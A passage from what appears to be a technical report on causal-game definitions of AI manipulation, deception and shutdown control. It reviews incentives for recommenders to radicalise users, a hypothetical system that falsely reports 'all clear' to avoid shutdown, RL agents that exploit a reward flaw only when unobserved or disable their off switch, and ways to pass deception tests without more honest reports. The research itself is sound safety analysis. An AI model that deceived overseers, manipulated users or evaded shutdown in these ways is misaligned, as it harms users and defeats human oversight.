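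Carroll and colleagues describe four elements that definitions of manipulation combine in different ways, but they do not settle on one definition. They concentrate on manipulation that a system's designers did not intend. A system might acquire it by imitating human text, for example, or by learning what gets clicks.

A system has an incentive to influence someone if doing so would increase its reward in training. This incentive alone doesn't amount to manipulation, because the system may never discover the opportunity. The incentive isn't strictly necessary for manipulation either, since an untrained system could manipulate someone by luck.

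Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends a behaviour if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects an objective. This excludes accidents, such as a harmful trick that a system tries once while exploring at random. They suggest measuring intent with Kenton and colleagues' experiments. If a system adapts in ways that preserve its influence over a person, the influence is probably planned. These criteria all concern the system, so the person can be a chance node, like the user in the addictive-content example.

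Covertness is the degree to which the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her behaviour, beliefs or preferences. On this account, someone who is aware of the influence has been persuaded if she agrees to it and coerced if she does not. The person must therefore have beliefs about the system and be able to agree or refuse. In a causal model, she needs a decision node and a subjective model that includes the system's policy.

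It is less clear whether a harm condition treats the person as an agent. Carroll and colleagues discuss a definition on which an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. This definition requires a measure of her welfare, but she doesn't have to make a decision. Other definitions count bypassing someone's reasoning as a harm in itself, so they apply only to someone who reasons.

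| Element | Must the person have decisions? | Must she have beliefs? |
|---|---|---|
| Incentives | No | No |
| Intent | No | No |
| Covertness | Yes | Yes, about the system |
| Harm | Only if harm includes bypassed reasoning | Only if harm includes bypassed reasoning |

The elements of a definition that require the person to be an agent are also harder to measure. Asking people whether a system influenced them may not help, because they can be wrong about how it works and being asked encourages them to say yes. Most of the causal work has been on incentives.

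### Instrumental control incentives

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, give the standard causal definition of an incentive to influence something. Suppose a recommender chooses between a balanced feed and an inflammatory one for a user with moderate opinions. The balanced feed leaves her opinions as they are and the inflammatory feed makes them extreme. Her daily clicks, which are the recommender's utility, depend on both the feed and her opinions:

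| Feed | Clicks if her opinions are moderate | Clicks if her opinions are extreme |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 5 | 3 |
| Inflammatory | 4 | 8 |

The recommender gets 5 clicks from the balanced feed and 8 from the inflammatory one, so it chooses the inflammatory feed. To find out whether the user's opinions matter to this choice, we can split the decision into two copies, one that affects only her opinions and one that affects everything else. If the first copy switches to "balanced" while the second stays at "inflammatory", she sees inflammatory posts but keeps her moderate opinions, and clicks fall from 8 to 4.

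The recommender has an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinions because expected clicks change when those opinions are set as if the recommender had made a different decision. If *X* is the user's opinions and *U* is clicks, the condition is that E[*U* with *X* set as if the decision had been *d*] ≠ E[*U*] for some decision *d*, and it must hold for every optimal policy.

An agent can have an incentive to control something without having an incentive to change it. If the 8 in the table were a 4, the balanced feed would be best. Making her opinions extreme while she saw that feed would reduce her clicks from 5 to 3. The recommender would therefore still have an instrumental control incentive on her opinions, but only to keep them moderate. This incentive concerns whether an optimal policy would gain or lose from separate control of the variable. Ward and colleagues contrast it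 with intention, which concerns an agent's reasons for choosing its policy.

Everitt and colleagues prove that a graph with one decision allows such an incentive exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through the variable to a utility. In this example, the path goes from the feed to the user's opinions to her clicks. The user's original opinions are not on such a path because the recommender can't choose them, even though it would benefit from doing so. Effects that don't influence the utility don't count either, however large they are.

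A modeller can apply this test without knowing any of the numbers in the table. However, the test shows only that some choice of numbers would create an incentive, and it can't compare the strength of two incentives. It also requires only that the user respond to each feed in a fixed way, so she appears in the graph as chance nodes.

### Rewarding predicted clicks

Everitt and colleagues proposed rewarding a recommender for predicted clicks instead of real ones to remove this incentive. If the model of the user's original opinions correctly describes a moderate user, it predicts 5 clicks for the balanced feed and 4 for the inflammatory one, so the recommender chooses the balanced feed. The feed can still change her opinions, but no causal path runs through her new opinions to the utility.

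Now suppose the designers fitted the predictor to a year of records from users who started out moderate. Those who saw the inflammatory feed became extreme and clicked 8 times a day, so the predictor now gives 8 for that feed. The recommender chooses it and the user becomes extreme, as in the original design.

This user's changed opinions still don't affect the prediction about her, so the ordinary graph stays the same. The way people's opinions generally respond to feeds does affect the prediction, but this appears only in Kenton and colleagues' mechanised graph. There, one arrow runs from the mechanism for influenced opinions to the mechanism for predicted clicks, and another runs from the mechanism for predicted clicks to the recommender's decision rule.

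An experimenter could check for this dependence. If people stopped becoming extreme and the designers refitted the predictor to new records, the predictor would give 4 for the inflammatory feed and the recommender would switch to the balanced one. Kenton and colleagues interpret this kind of adaptation as goal-directed influence on the user. A predictor that describes only the original user would give 5 for the balanced feed and 4 for the inflammatory one, whether or not people became extreme. Everitt and colleagues meant this second kind, and suggested training such a predictor to predict the clicks each post would get if users saw it on its own.

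Ward and colleagues' definition of intention would not identify the problem either. If someone secretly stopped this user's opinions from changing, the prediction would still be 8 and the recommender would lose nothing, so by this definition it does not intend to change her. But its policy works by changing people like her, which seems just as worrying.

The design therefore violates Kenton and colleagues' condition for trusting graphical incentive analysis, which is that no arrows go into the mechanisms of chance or utility nodes. Any system fitted to data about people's behaviour can easily violate it too.

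### When the user adapts to the recommender

People can violate the condition too. Kenton and colleagues note that humans may be almost perfect agents in some contexts and "manipulable like tools" in others. Suppose a user would enjoy a story about a celebrity but doesn't click on it, because she knows that one click would fill her feed with celebrities. She would click on it if the recommender stopped reacting to clicks, so her rule for clicking depends on the recommender's policy.

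A modeller can't rely on the test whether the person's click is labelled as a chance node or a decision. If it is a chance node, its mechanism has an incoming arrow and the condition fails. Labelling it as a decision can remove that problem, but the graph then has two decisions, and Everitt and colleagues proved their theorem for graphs with a single decision.

One way round this is to assume that everyone except the agent being studied follows a fixed policy, as Everitt, Fox and colleagues describe in a forum post on incentives. They add that this assumption is not always appropriate, because policies do adapt. The test can still be used when no other mechanism adapts to the particular change the modeller is considering.

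But a graph of a recommender doesn't always have to show the user as an agent. People often change their opinions after reading something without choosing to, and would do so whether or not it benefited them. So a chance node may represent a user's opinions fairly well even if it represents their clicks poorly.

### Path-specific objectives

The predicted-clicks design is one case of a more general method. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, start by dividing the world into delicate state and everything else. A part of the world is delicate if it is hard to say what we want for it and easy for a motivated system to damage. A person's political beliefs are one example. Designers then train the agent on a path-specific objective, which ignores any reward that the agent gets by way of the delicate state:

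1. Choose a default action or policy.
2. Estimate what the delicate state would be under that default.
3. Reward each action for what it would achieve if the delicate state took this estimated value.

With the balanced feed as the default, the user's opinions count as moderate whatever the recommender does. The balanced feed is then worth 5 and the other feed 4, so the recommender chooses the balanced one. If simulating a default policy is too difficult, designers can use a rule for how opinions normally develop, or fix opinions at their current value. Fixing them is equivalent to predicting clicks with a frozen model of the user.

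Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long route gives a reward of 1. A short route would give 10, but a person blocks it, and the agent can barge the person into a river. An ordinary agent does so and gets 10. An agent with a path-specific objective computes its reward as though the person will stay on the path, so it takes the long route. If the person ends up in the river for some other reason, it takes the short route. When the researchers made the agent act at random a tenth of the time, it sometimes barged the person into the river by accident and then took the short route, which raised its average reward from 1 to 1.43.

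This example represents the person as a variable with two values, "path" and "river". The person can't decide to step aside, and the agent can't ask them to. The method doesn't need a more detailed model of the person, because it protects people by removing the agent's reason to move them, and it would protect a vase in the same way.

Farquhar and colleagues also simulated a recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. The simulation assumed that users became more interested in whatever they saw, so this was not something the users chose. All three ways of setting the default reduced the change in users' preferences without meaningfully reducing the accuracy of the recommendations, but even random recommendations changed preferences somewhat. Removing an incentive is safe only if the delicate state is also stable, meaning that unmotivated actions are unlikely to damage it,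 and the researchers say stability is hard to prove.

The method depends heavily on how the designer labels the person. The designer has to decide which parts of her are delicate, a choice Farquhar and colleagues call a complicated ethical decision, and has to observe those parts well enough to estimate them. The estimate must not depend on the agent's action, even indirectly. If she would read her feed differently once she knew how the platform chose it, she may respond differently under the new policy than under the default one, and a designer who treats her as a chance node will miss that difference.

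### A tutor that changes what a student believes

The two treatments of the person give different results for an app that chooses maths exercises. The app's reward is the student's test score. Her beliefs about fractions lie on the path from the exercises to the score, so the app has an instrumental control incentive on them. She signed up knowing that the app would choose exercises to change her beliefs.

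Carroll and colleagues mention a cautious proposal to count all intentional influence on people as manipulation, whether or not it is harmful. This proposal treats the student as a state that the system should not shift, and it counts the app as manipulating her. They object that the app would be useless without this influence and that people can meaningfully consent to it. If the student is an agent who knows what the app is doing and agrees to it, the app is teaching her rather than manipulating her.

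Now suppose the company told her it picks the exercises at random for a research study, and that she would have refused if she had known the truth. The exercises, her answers, the app's reward and the graph of its incentives are the same as before, but the influence is now covert. To represent the difference, a modeller has to add her decision to take part and her false belief about the app's policy. Adding a mechanism node for that policy would let the modeller apply the behavioural test, because she takes part as though she had observed that the exercises were random, and would refuse if she observed that they were not.

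A designer using path-specific objectives could allow ordinary teaching by not labelling beliefs about fractions as delicate. But this would also allow covert teaching, because the label depends on the kind of belief and not on whether the student has agreed to change it.

Treating the person as a state still has an advantage when nobody knows what she believes about the system. A regulator can see from a recommender's design, without interviewing users, that it benefits from changing their opinions. *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, a 2023 analysis of the Act's terms on manipulation, similarly accepts covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but warns that relying on it can backfire.

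### Bypassing a person's reasoning

Newer definitions mostly describe the person as someone who reasons. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines manipulation as influencing someone's decisions by deliberately bypassing or weakening their capacity to reason. A variable that only responds to a feed has no such capacity, so on this definition the user in the recommender's graph can't be manipulated.

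Manipulation that bypasses a person's reasoning is difficult to model in a structural causal game, because a decision-maker in such a game normally chooses the best policy given what she observes, and a person whose reasoning has been bypassed does not. She starts as an agent but behaves more like a mechanism for a while, so the model has to describe her both ways.

We could use the adaptation test to look for this change. Suppose a shopper normally buys less when prices rise, but buys at any price when a countdown timer is running. The timer has stopped her from adapting to price, which she cares about. This would be evidence of manipulation but not proof, since habit or tiredness could have the same effect.

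Pressure, by contrast, relies on the victim's reasoning, because a threat succeeds only if the victim compares the consequences of refusing and giving in. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) counts both kinds of influence as manipulation if the person's response benefits the system. Carroll and colleagues would classify open pressure as coercion. The 2021 definition also includes some influence that many people would welcome, such as graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking.

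*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Human Thought* (2025) counts influence as manipulation only if somebody intentionally designed it to bypass the person's reasoning and it creates unequal outcomes for her and whoever is using the AI. This definition attributes the intention to the people behind the system rather than to the system itself. It would exclude a recommender that learned to make its users extreme against its designers' wishes, although Carroll and colleagues most wanted to cover that kind of case.

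*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective hidden from her. The researchers studied whether an interface that discloses manipulation can counteract it, which assumes that users will act on what they learn. But they measured the effect by how far users' beliefs shifted. This treats the user as a state rather than an agent, and it can't distinguish manipulation from good advice, which also shifts beliefs. The researchers knew the objective was hidden because they had set up the manipulative system themselves. An outsider who saw only the shift in a real user's beliefs would have to find out what the system's objective was and whether the user knew it.

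## Who has to count as an agent for a human to be in control?

A person can stay in control of a system that influences her if she can still stop it when she needs to. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) define this kind of control for the simplest instruction, to shut down. Their example is a future chatbot trained to keep people talking for as long as possible. It could steer the conversation so that a user never asks to stop, or open a new window when she does.

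Carey and Everitt's definition is a version of corrigibility, a term that Nate Soares and colleagues introduced in 2015 for systems that accept correction. Soares and colleagues required, among other things, that a system tolerate being switched off and not try to manipulate or deceive its programmers. Carey and Everitt replace the ban on manipulation with a condition on what the human ends up doing.

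### The shutdown problem

A shutdown problem is a causal game with one agent, the AI, and a path through five variables:

D₁ → H → D₂ → S → U

- D₁ is the AI's first decision, such as how to steer the conversation.
- H is the human's request, where 0 means "shut down".
- D₂ is the AI's second decision, such as whether to comply.
- S is what actually happens, where 0 means that the AI and any subagents have shut down.
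- U is the human's utility.

D₂ and S are separate because the AI might decide to comply after creating other programs that keep running. The human might also be able to pull the plug, in which case H affects S whatever the AI decides. A model can contain further variables, such as the user's latent values in the chatbot example, which determine whether she benefits from the conversation.

Carey and Everitt focus on the AI's decision problem, so they model the human's request, H, as a chance node, or in their terms "a structure node rather than a decision node". The human has a utility, some information and a fixed rule for making requests, but no policy to choose and no beliefs. This lets the definition cover any human behaviour, however irrational.

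The adaptation test would often classify the request differently. If conversations with the chatbot became bad for a user, she would probably ask to stop more often, and she would do so to avoid those consequences. By that test, she is an agent and the request is her decision.

### Shutdown instructability

Let *i* be the information the human has when she makes her request, and let U₀ be the utility she would get if S were set to 0. An AI's policy is shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

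- Obedience: P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. If an intervention sets the request to "shut down", the AI certainly shuts down.
- Vigilance: if E[U | *i*] < E[U₀ | *i*], then H = 0. The human asks for shutdown whenever her information makes continuing worse than stopping, and the AI's policy must ensure this with probability 1.
- Caution: E[U₀] ≥ 0. Shutting the AI down does no harm on average, where 0 is a neutral level of utility.

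Without caution, an AI could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable, since a vigilant human would then have no reason to switch it off. A weak version of shutdown instructability requires obedience only to requests that the human actually makes under the AI's policy.

Carey and Everitt prove that the three conditions guarantee appropriate shutdown, no expected harm to the user and a form of autonomy. The harm result holds because, whatever the human sees, either continuing is at least as good as stopping, or she asks for shutdown and the AI obeys. The policy is therefore at least as good for her on average as always shutting down, which is at least neutral under the caution condition.

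Suppose a conversation is worth 1 to half of the chatbot's users and −1 to the other half, and stopping is worth 0. If the chatbot doesn't try to influence users' requests and obeys them, the average utility is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5.

Now suppose the chatbot manipulates users so that those who would have asked to stop ask to continue, and vice versa, and then does the opposite of what they ask. The average is still 0.5, and the chatbot still has what Carey and Everitt call shutdown alignment, which means that it shuts down with probability 1 whenever E[U | *i*] < E[U₀ | *i*]. This condition can hold even if no one asks for the shutdown.

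Non-obstruction requires the AI's policy to be at least as good for the human as shutting down, even if she changed her mind. To test this, the modeller changes her utility, together with the way she makes requests, and checks that E[U] ≥ E[U₀] still holds. (The paper prints a strict inequality, but calls the condition "weakly" outperforming shutdown.) The manipulative chatbot fails this test because, if users came to care only about being obeyed, it would give them a utility of −1, compared with 0 for shutting down.

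Carey and Everitt prove that a policy is obedient and ensures vigilance exactly when it is non-obstructive under every change that preserves vigilance. The result does not include caution, so a non-obstructive AI can still make itself indispensable.

The paired changes reintroduce the human's agency. Kenton and colleagues would run an experiment to test whether her rule for making requests responds to a change in her utility. Carey and Everitt have the modeller specify both the change in her utility and the change in her rule. The request is a chance node in each version of the model, but someone still has to know how she would adapt from one version to the next.

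### Can influence be inappropriate if the human has no beliefs?

Carey and Everitt write that the AI must "not inappropriately influence" the user's decision to disengage if she is to be in control. The definition of vigilance makes this precise without mentioning beliefs. Its formula calculates expectations from the AI's actual policy and the objective probabilities. The user only has to respond correctly to her information, for whatever reason. Someone who always asks for shutdown is vigilant, no matter how little she knows.

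The pumping station's system is shutdown instructable even though it deceives the operator every time it is faulty. It is sound nine mornings in ten and always reports "all clear", but it would obey a request to switch off. Leaving it on has the higher expected value for the operator, so vigilance does not require her to request a shutdown. Caution also holds, because shutting down is worth 0.1 on average.

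Carey and Everitt claim that a cautious agent that ensures vigilance cannot avoid shutdown by deception or by withholding information. This example suggests the claim is too strong. If the system reported honestly, the operator would switch it off one morning in ten. It avoids this by always reporting "all clear". The conditions rule out only deception that leaves the human making a bad bet, given what she can see and how the system really behaves.

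The condition can also fail because of a mistake that the AI did not cause. Suppose the system is sound with probability 0.4, but the operator thinks the probability is 0.9. She leaves it on when switching it off would be better in expectation, so she is not vigilant. To meet the condition, the system would have to make up for her mistaken model, for instance by reporting honestly.

| True chance that the system is sound | System's reports | Is she deceived on faulty mornings? | Is she vigilant? |
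|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Always "all clear" | Yes | Yes |
| 0.4 | Always "all clear" | Yes | No |
| 0.4 | Honest | No | Yes |

So vigilance is a separate concept from both deception and manipulation. Carey and Everitt accept that a shutdown instructable AI could still influence a person's mood, her preferences or her instructions about other things, if it did enough good to compensate. For example, it might cure cancer while manipulating her into giving it more computing power. It could even manipulate her into being vigilant.

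A modeller can therefore state a condition on the request without saying what the human believes, but that condition restricts the results of the influence, not the means. To forbid lying or pressure whatever their results, the modeller must define them separately.

Carey and Everitt deliberately left the AI's intentions out of their conditions. This makes the conditions easier to test than a ban on attempted manipulation, and they apply even if the AI does not maximise anything. A frozen policy that fails the adaptation test can still be shutdown instructable. A timer that always sends the shutdown signal could stand in for the human and would count as perfectly vigilant.

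*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) requires much more for oversight to be effective: the overseer must have causal power, access to relevant knowledge, self-control and fitting intentions. The timer has only causal power.

Another approach is to remove the AI's incentive to influence the shutdown request, as path-specific objectives do for delicate parts of the world. This also treats the request as a variable to leave alone, and it does not guarantee vigilance. In one of Carey and Everitt's examples, the human wants shutdown half the time, and manipulation may stop her from asking for it. An AI that is indifferent to her request still manipulates her because doing so increases its reward in another way. Her expected utility is −1/4, so she would be better off if the AI always shut down.

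They propose an algorithm that maximises the AI's reward subject to the three conditions. It works by construction, but two of the conditions, vigilance and caution, refer to the human's true utility. As they acknowledge, a designer who knew that utility could have the AI maximise it instead. They suggest approximations, such as having AI advisers debate a plan in front of the human.

### Overrides that a system learns to ignore

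Some overseers replace the system's action with another instead of making requests. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extends the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which a system repeatedly observes a state, acts and receives a reward. In the paper's modified-action decision process, a function P(*a* | π, *s*) gives the probability that action *a* actually happens when the system follows policy π in state *s*.

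The human appears only as this function, with no utility, information or beliefs of her own. The function can depend on the whole policy, because a supervisor might inspect or simulate the system before letting it act. The same function can also represent a damaged motor instead of a human.

In one experiment, the system chooses between doing a task in a simulation and doing it in reality, and gets the opposite of its choice 10% of the time. Completing the task earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality. Exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. Before the system acts in reality, a supervisor simulates its policy. If the system would exploit the flaw in simulation, she makes it abort, which earns −3.

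Langlois and Everitt trained four algorithms 100 times each. The rewards below follow from these payoffs, and the last row shows an honest policy for comparison.

| Algorithm | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
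| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 |
| Honest policy | Reality | Completes | Completes | 1.8 |

The differences come from what each algorithm estimates. Q-learning learns the value of the action that actually happened, assuming the system will be free to choose the best action from then on. An override therefore only adds data about the replacement action. Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning converges to the policy that would be best if nobody ever intervened, as long as it experiences every action in every state often enough.

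The two versions of Sarsa estimate the value of continuing with the current policy. Virtual Sarsa uses the next action the policy would have chosen, so it also ignores overrides. Empirical Sarsa uses the next action that actually happens, so it accounts for future overrides but not for an override in the current step. Evolution strategies compare the total rewards of whole policies, which in this experiment favours a policy that behaves well only when the supervisor is simulating it.

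Langlois and Everitt argue that the two lowest-scoring algorithms may be preferable, because they make the flaw in the reward obvious to the supervisor.

Each algorithm's causal diagram shows the structure it optimises, which may differ from the structure of the real environment. Q-learning's diagram, for example, contains no override. Such a diagram serves as a subjective model, but it comes from the training method, so no one has to ask what the system believes. Kenton and colleagues assume that agents respond optimally, so in their version of this setting the system's decision rules respond to changes in how the human overrides it. The same experiment on a Q-learner would show no response to the human's overrides, although the Q-learner would still count as an agent because it responds to rewards.

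Algorithms that ignore overrides also ignore damage to themselves. In two small grid worlds, Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa did not disable their off switch, but they drank whisky that made their later actions partly random. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies avoided the whisky but disabled the off switch. A designer can sometimes get an agent that avoids the whisky and leaves the off switch alone by treating the whisky's effects as part of the environment and the supervisor's interventions as overrides.

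The convergence proofs cover algorithms that store a separate value for every state and action, so they don't show what large neural networks will learn. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, add that the distinction matters during training but not for a fixed policy. They model an override in deployment as the system moving into a shutdown state, after which humans choose what happens.

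### An overseer with the same goal as the system

The discovery procedure can also merge a human overseer and a robot into one agent if they share a utility. A modeller could still calculate obedience, vigilance and caution, because none of the formulas depends on which agent each decision belongs to. But the request would become a message between two parts of the same agent, so it would no longer make sense to ask whether the human controls the robot.

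The human and robot merge into one agent when the robot's goal matches the human's, which is what designers usually want. But the robot still needs oversight because the two may know different things, which a model with one merged agent doesn't show. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that an AI may avoid shutdown even if the human is rational and both get the same payoffs. Giving either of them more information can make the AI defer more or less often.

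Kenton and colleagues suggest that a condition called sufficient recall might separate the human from the robot. An agent satisfies it if the dependencies among the agent's decision rules contain no loops. How the human should signal her preferences depends on how the robot will interpret her signals, and the robot's interpretation depends on how she signals, so their rules form a loop. If the procedure assigned both rules to one agent, that agent would violate the condition, which would indicate a mistake.

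### Newer models of the human

In the off-switch game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, a robot that is unsure what the human wants can treat her attempt to switch it off as evidence that it should stop. *The Veto Variable* (2026) contrasts this with treating human override as a penalty unrelated to the robot's goal. Modelling the human as a source of information can give the robot a reason to preserve its off switch, but that reason weakens if the human is irrational or the robot is overconfident.

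Other recent models give the human very different roles:

- *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) makes the AI's goal part of the state of the world. When the developer updates the goal, this appears as a change in the AI's environment.
- *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) represents the human's preference, and whether she acts rationally, as random variables.
- *The Oversight Game* (2025) models human–AI interaction as a game but does not rely on uncertainty about what she wants. It studies when to use oversight if there is only a limited amount available.

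*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) models the human as a player with her own observations and policy. The AI can act, wait for her decision or shut itself down. It maximises a weighted sum of five utilities: deferring to the human, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. The weights give safety priority over the task. Nayebi proves that in a single round the AI always waits for the human and sends only true messages.

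The truthfulness utility compares each message with the facts and the AI's observations, not with what the human believes. It would penalise the pumping station's false "all clear", which vigilance allows. But it would give the highest score to silence, and to true stories about plane crashes that frighten a friend out of flying. Nayebi also proves that an AI can be corrigible without benefiting the human, and can benefit the human without being corrigible. To show that this design benefits the human, Nayebi has to assume that the human is vigilant.

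*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) gives the human explicit beliefs. In one example, a warehouse robot proposes to grab an item quickly from a high shelf, and its sensors show that a bracket is about to give way. The operator knows how much she values speed and safety, but she can't see the bracket. She thinks there is a 30% chance of a hazard. The action is worth 430 on average if the shelf is safe and −840 if it is not, so she expects a value of 0.7 × 430 + 0.3 × (−840) = 49, compared with 0 for stopping the robot.

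The operator would therefore let the robot go ahead even if it asked her. Asking carries a penalty of 100, so the robot doesn't ask, and the shelf collapses. She is vigilant by Carey and Everitt's definition, because continuing looks better to her than stopping, given the information she has. The robot is not obedient, because in this game she can't stop it unless it asks.

If the operator knew that the robot asked only when it had found a hazard, she would know to stop it whenever it asked. Tong calculates that this arrangement would be worth 96 more on average than never asking, even after subtracting the loss from asking. The arrangement depends on what the operator believes about the robot's policy, which a chance node with a fixed rule cannot represent.

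## Can one attribution serve all three definitions?

A tester who wants to know whether an AI system deceives her, manipulates her or stays under her control is asking three questions about one system. Ideally, she could answer them all with the same attribution. But the definitions have different requirements:

| Definition | Who must be an agent? | Which beliefs matter? | Whose model decides? |
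|---|---|---|---|
| Deception (three conditions) | The AI and the person | Both parties' behavioural beliefs about the values of variables | The AI's for intention, the modeller's for the rest |
| Manipulation as an instrumental control incentive | The AI | None | The modeller's |
| Manipulation as covert influence | The AI and the person | The person's beliefs about the AI's policy | The person's, compared with the modeller's |
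| Control (shutdown instructability) | Neither, though the AI must have decision nodes | None, only the information that the person has | The modeller's, including the person's true utility |

The definitions also apply to games with different numbers of agents and decisions. Ward and colleagues define intention for one agent making one decision, but in a shutdown problem the AI makes two decisions, and deception requires two agents. Hammond and colleagues point out that research on incentives has covered only single agents making single decisions, and they hope causal games will provide a basis for extending it.

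Some links between the definitions already exist. Ward and colleagues list deception and manipulation among the concepts that depend on intention. Sahbane and colleagues use path-specific objectives to remove the paths in a game that give an agent an incentive to deceive. Carey and Everitt think that a direct formal definition of corrigibility would probably need a definition of intent. But none of these papers applies one attribution to all three definitions, so the comparison above, the extended game below and the conditions at the end of this section are this report's own analysis.

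### A person with two labels

The definitions conflict most obviously in how they model the person. Her response has to be a decision node in the definition of deception, because the test of belief depends on what policy she would choose if she could observe the truth. In the definition of control, her request is a chance node with a fixed rule.

These labels are compatible for some purposes. A modeller can treat the person as an agent, work out her policy, and then put that policy into the model as a fixed rule to check obedience and vigilance.

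This works in only one direction. If a model contains only the rule "leave the system on after 'all clear'", nobody can work out from it what the operator would do if she could see a fault. The rule also becomes outdated once she learns that the game has changed. Suppose the owners of the pumping station install a cheaper system that always reports "all clear" but is sound only 40% of the time, and they tell the operator. She would switch it off. A modeller using her old rule would predict that she leaves it on, which is now the worse choice, and would wrongly conclude that she is not vigilant. Carey and Everitt describe shutdown instructability as a joint property of the AI and a particular human, so a result for one rule does not carry over to another.

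The AI's model of the person can also differ from the modeller's because of the way engineers trained it. One of the control methods that Carey and Everitt analyse, called causal indifference, has the AI maximise

E[*Rᴺ* | do(*H* = 1)] + E[*Rˢ* | do(*H* = 0)],

where *Rᴺ* is its normal reward, *Rˢ* is a reward for shutting down, and *H* is the human's request, with 0 meaning "shut down". Both terms fix the request from outside, so nothing the AI does can affect the request in this calculation.

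Suppose engineers train the pumping station's system in this way, and its normal reward includes an extra 2 for every "all clear" because the company likes tidy records. On a faulty morning, with the request fixed at "continue", reporting "all clear" earns 2 + 2 = 4 and reporting "fault" earns 2 + 1 = 3. The system therefore reports "all clear", and the operator falsely believes that nothing is wrong. If we take the calculation as the system's subjective model, the system can't intend to influence her request, because nothing in that model affects the request, and so it does not deceive her by the three conditions.

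That verdict is defensible, since misleading her is a side effect. But it means engineers can make a system pass a test for deception by changing the model it uses to plan, without making its reports more accurate.

### False beliefs in agents who know the game

A deeper conflict is over what agents know. Kenton and colleagues' correctness theorem holds only for agents who know about every change to the game, but deception requires a target who is wrong about something.

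These requirements are compatible when the target is wrong about the value of a variable on one occasion. In the war game, for example, the target knows the game's mechanisms but can't see whether this signaller is weak, so its false belief is about an ordinary variable and doesn't contradict what it knows. This kind of deception can go on forever, because the target has no better policy available.

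The requirements clash when the target is wrong about the structure of the game. Suppose the operator thinks the old system is sound with probability 0.9, but the true probability is 0.4. An experimenter tests whether she is an agent by changing the failure rate and watching what she does with the switch. If he tells her each new rate, she adapts and counts as an agent, but she is never wrong about the rate. If he doesn't tell her, she leaves the system on whatever the rate, so she looks like a chance node, and chance nodes have no beliefs. Neither version of the experiment can show that she is both an agent and mistaken about the failure rate.

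The best solution is to separate the two questions. The experimenter can use the informed trials to show that the operator would adapt if she knew about a change, and then ask what she believes when nobody has told her anything. Kenton and colleagues' weaker guarantee allows this because it requires only that the agent can respond to some relevant change, not that she already knows the current situation.

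A mechanised causal graph has no node for the failure rate that the operator believes the system has. Each ordinary variable has exactly one mechanism node, and the node for the system's condition contains the real failure rate. The subjective games of Foxabbott and colleagues can represent the operator's belief separately. Secretly changing the failure rate then affects only the objective game, while announcing the change also affects the operator's subjective game.

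Learning tends to close the gap between the two games. Suppose the operator initially thinks there is a 99% chance that the system is sound 90% of the time and a 1% chance that it is sound 40% of the time. Each faulty morning multiplies the odds of the lower figure by 0.6/0.1 = 6, and each sound morning multiplies them by 0.4/0.9. After five faulty mornings and two sound ones, those odds have risen from 1:99 to more than 15:1. She now thinks that the system is sound with probability 0.43, so she starts switching it off.

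She can make this correction only if she sees whether the system was faulty and did not rule out the truth from the start. If she had given the lower figure a probability of zero, no number of floods would have changed her mind. Deception that relies on a structural mistake is therefore less stable than a bluff in the war game, unless the target gets little feedback or is certain of the wrong model.

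The AI's own mistakes about structure can undermine control too. Carey and Everitt study an AI that tries to maximise the human's utility and has to learn about it from her behaviour. They prove that it will shut down whenever it should under four conditions:

- It knows her preferences.
- It can bring about its own shutdown.
- She never asks it to shut down unnecessarily.
- It knows everything that she has observed.

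The AI in the evaluation game would violate the last condition even if it wanted only to help, because it thinks the human sees only its report.

### Inferring beliefs and goals together

So far, we have taken the operator's goal as given. An outsider who must infer both her goal and her beliefs has a harder problem, because many combinations of the two fit the same behaviour.

The philosopher Donald Davidson described a similar problem in interpreting speech. If a friend sees a ketch sail past and calls it a yawl, she may have mistaken one kind of boat for another, or she may use the word differently from us. We need to know what she means to find out what she believes, and vice versa. Davidson recommended a principle of charity, which is to assume that people are mostly right and mostly consistent by our own standards.

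Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann (2018) proved a related result about goals in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They divide an explanation of an agent's policy into a reward and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes any biases. Many such pairs fit any given policy. The operator might want a dry station and plan well, want a flooded station and plan as badly as possible, or have no goal and just follow a rule. All three explanations predict the same behaviour in every situation, so observing her further cannot distinguish them. They also showed that preferring simple explanations does not solve the problem, because some absurd pairs are about as simple as any others. A false belief is one way for a planner to go wrong, so the same ambiguity affects beliefs.

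Researchers who work on causal models often resolve the ambiguity by assuming either the agent's beliefs or its goals and inferring the other. Kenton and colleagues assume that agents know about changes and infer which variables they value, while Richens and Everitt start from a known utility function and infer the agent's causal model. Each assumption is a kind of interpretive charity, and a modeller who combines them carelessly will argue in a circle. For example, if he infers the operator's goal by assuming that she knows the game, he can't then use that goal to show that she is wrong about the game.

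One reply is that experiments can separate explanations that passive observation cannot. The two earlier descriptions of the operator give her the same expected utilities. In one, she mistakenly thinks the system is sound with probability 0.9. In the other, she knows the probability is 0.4 but has utilities of 2.25 for leaving a sound system on and 1/6 for switching off a faulty one.

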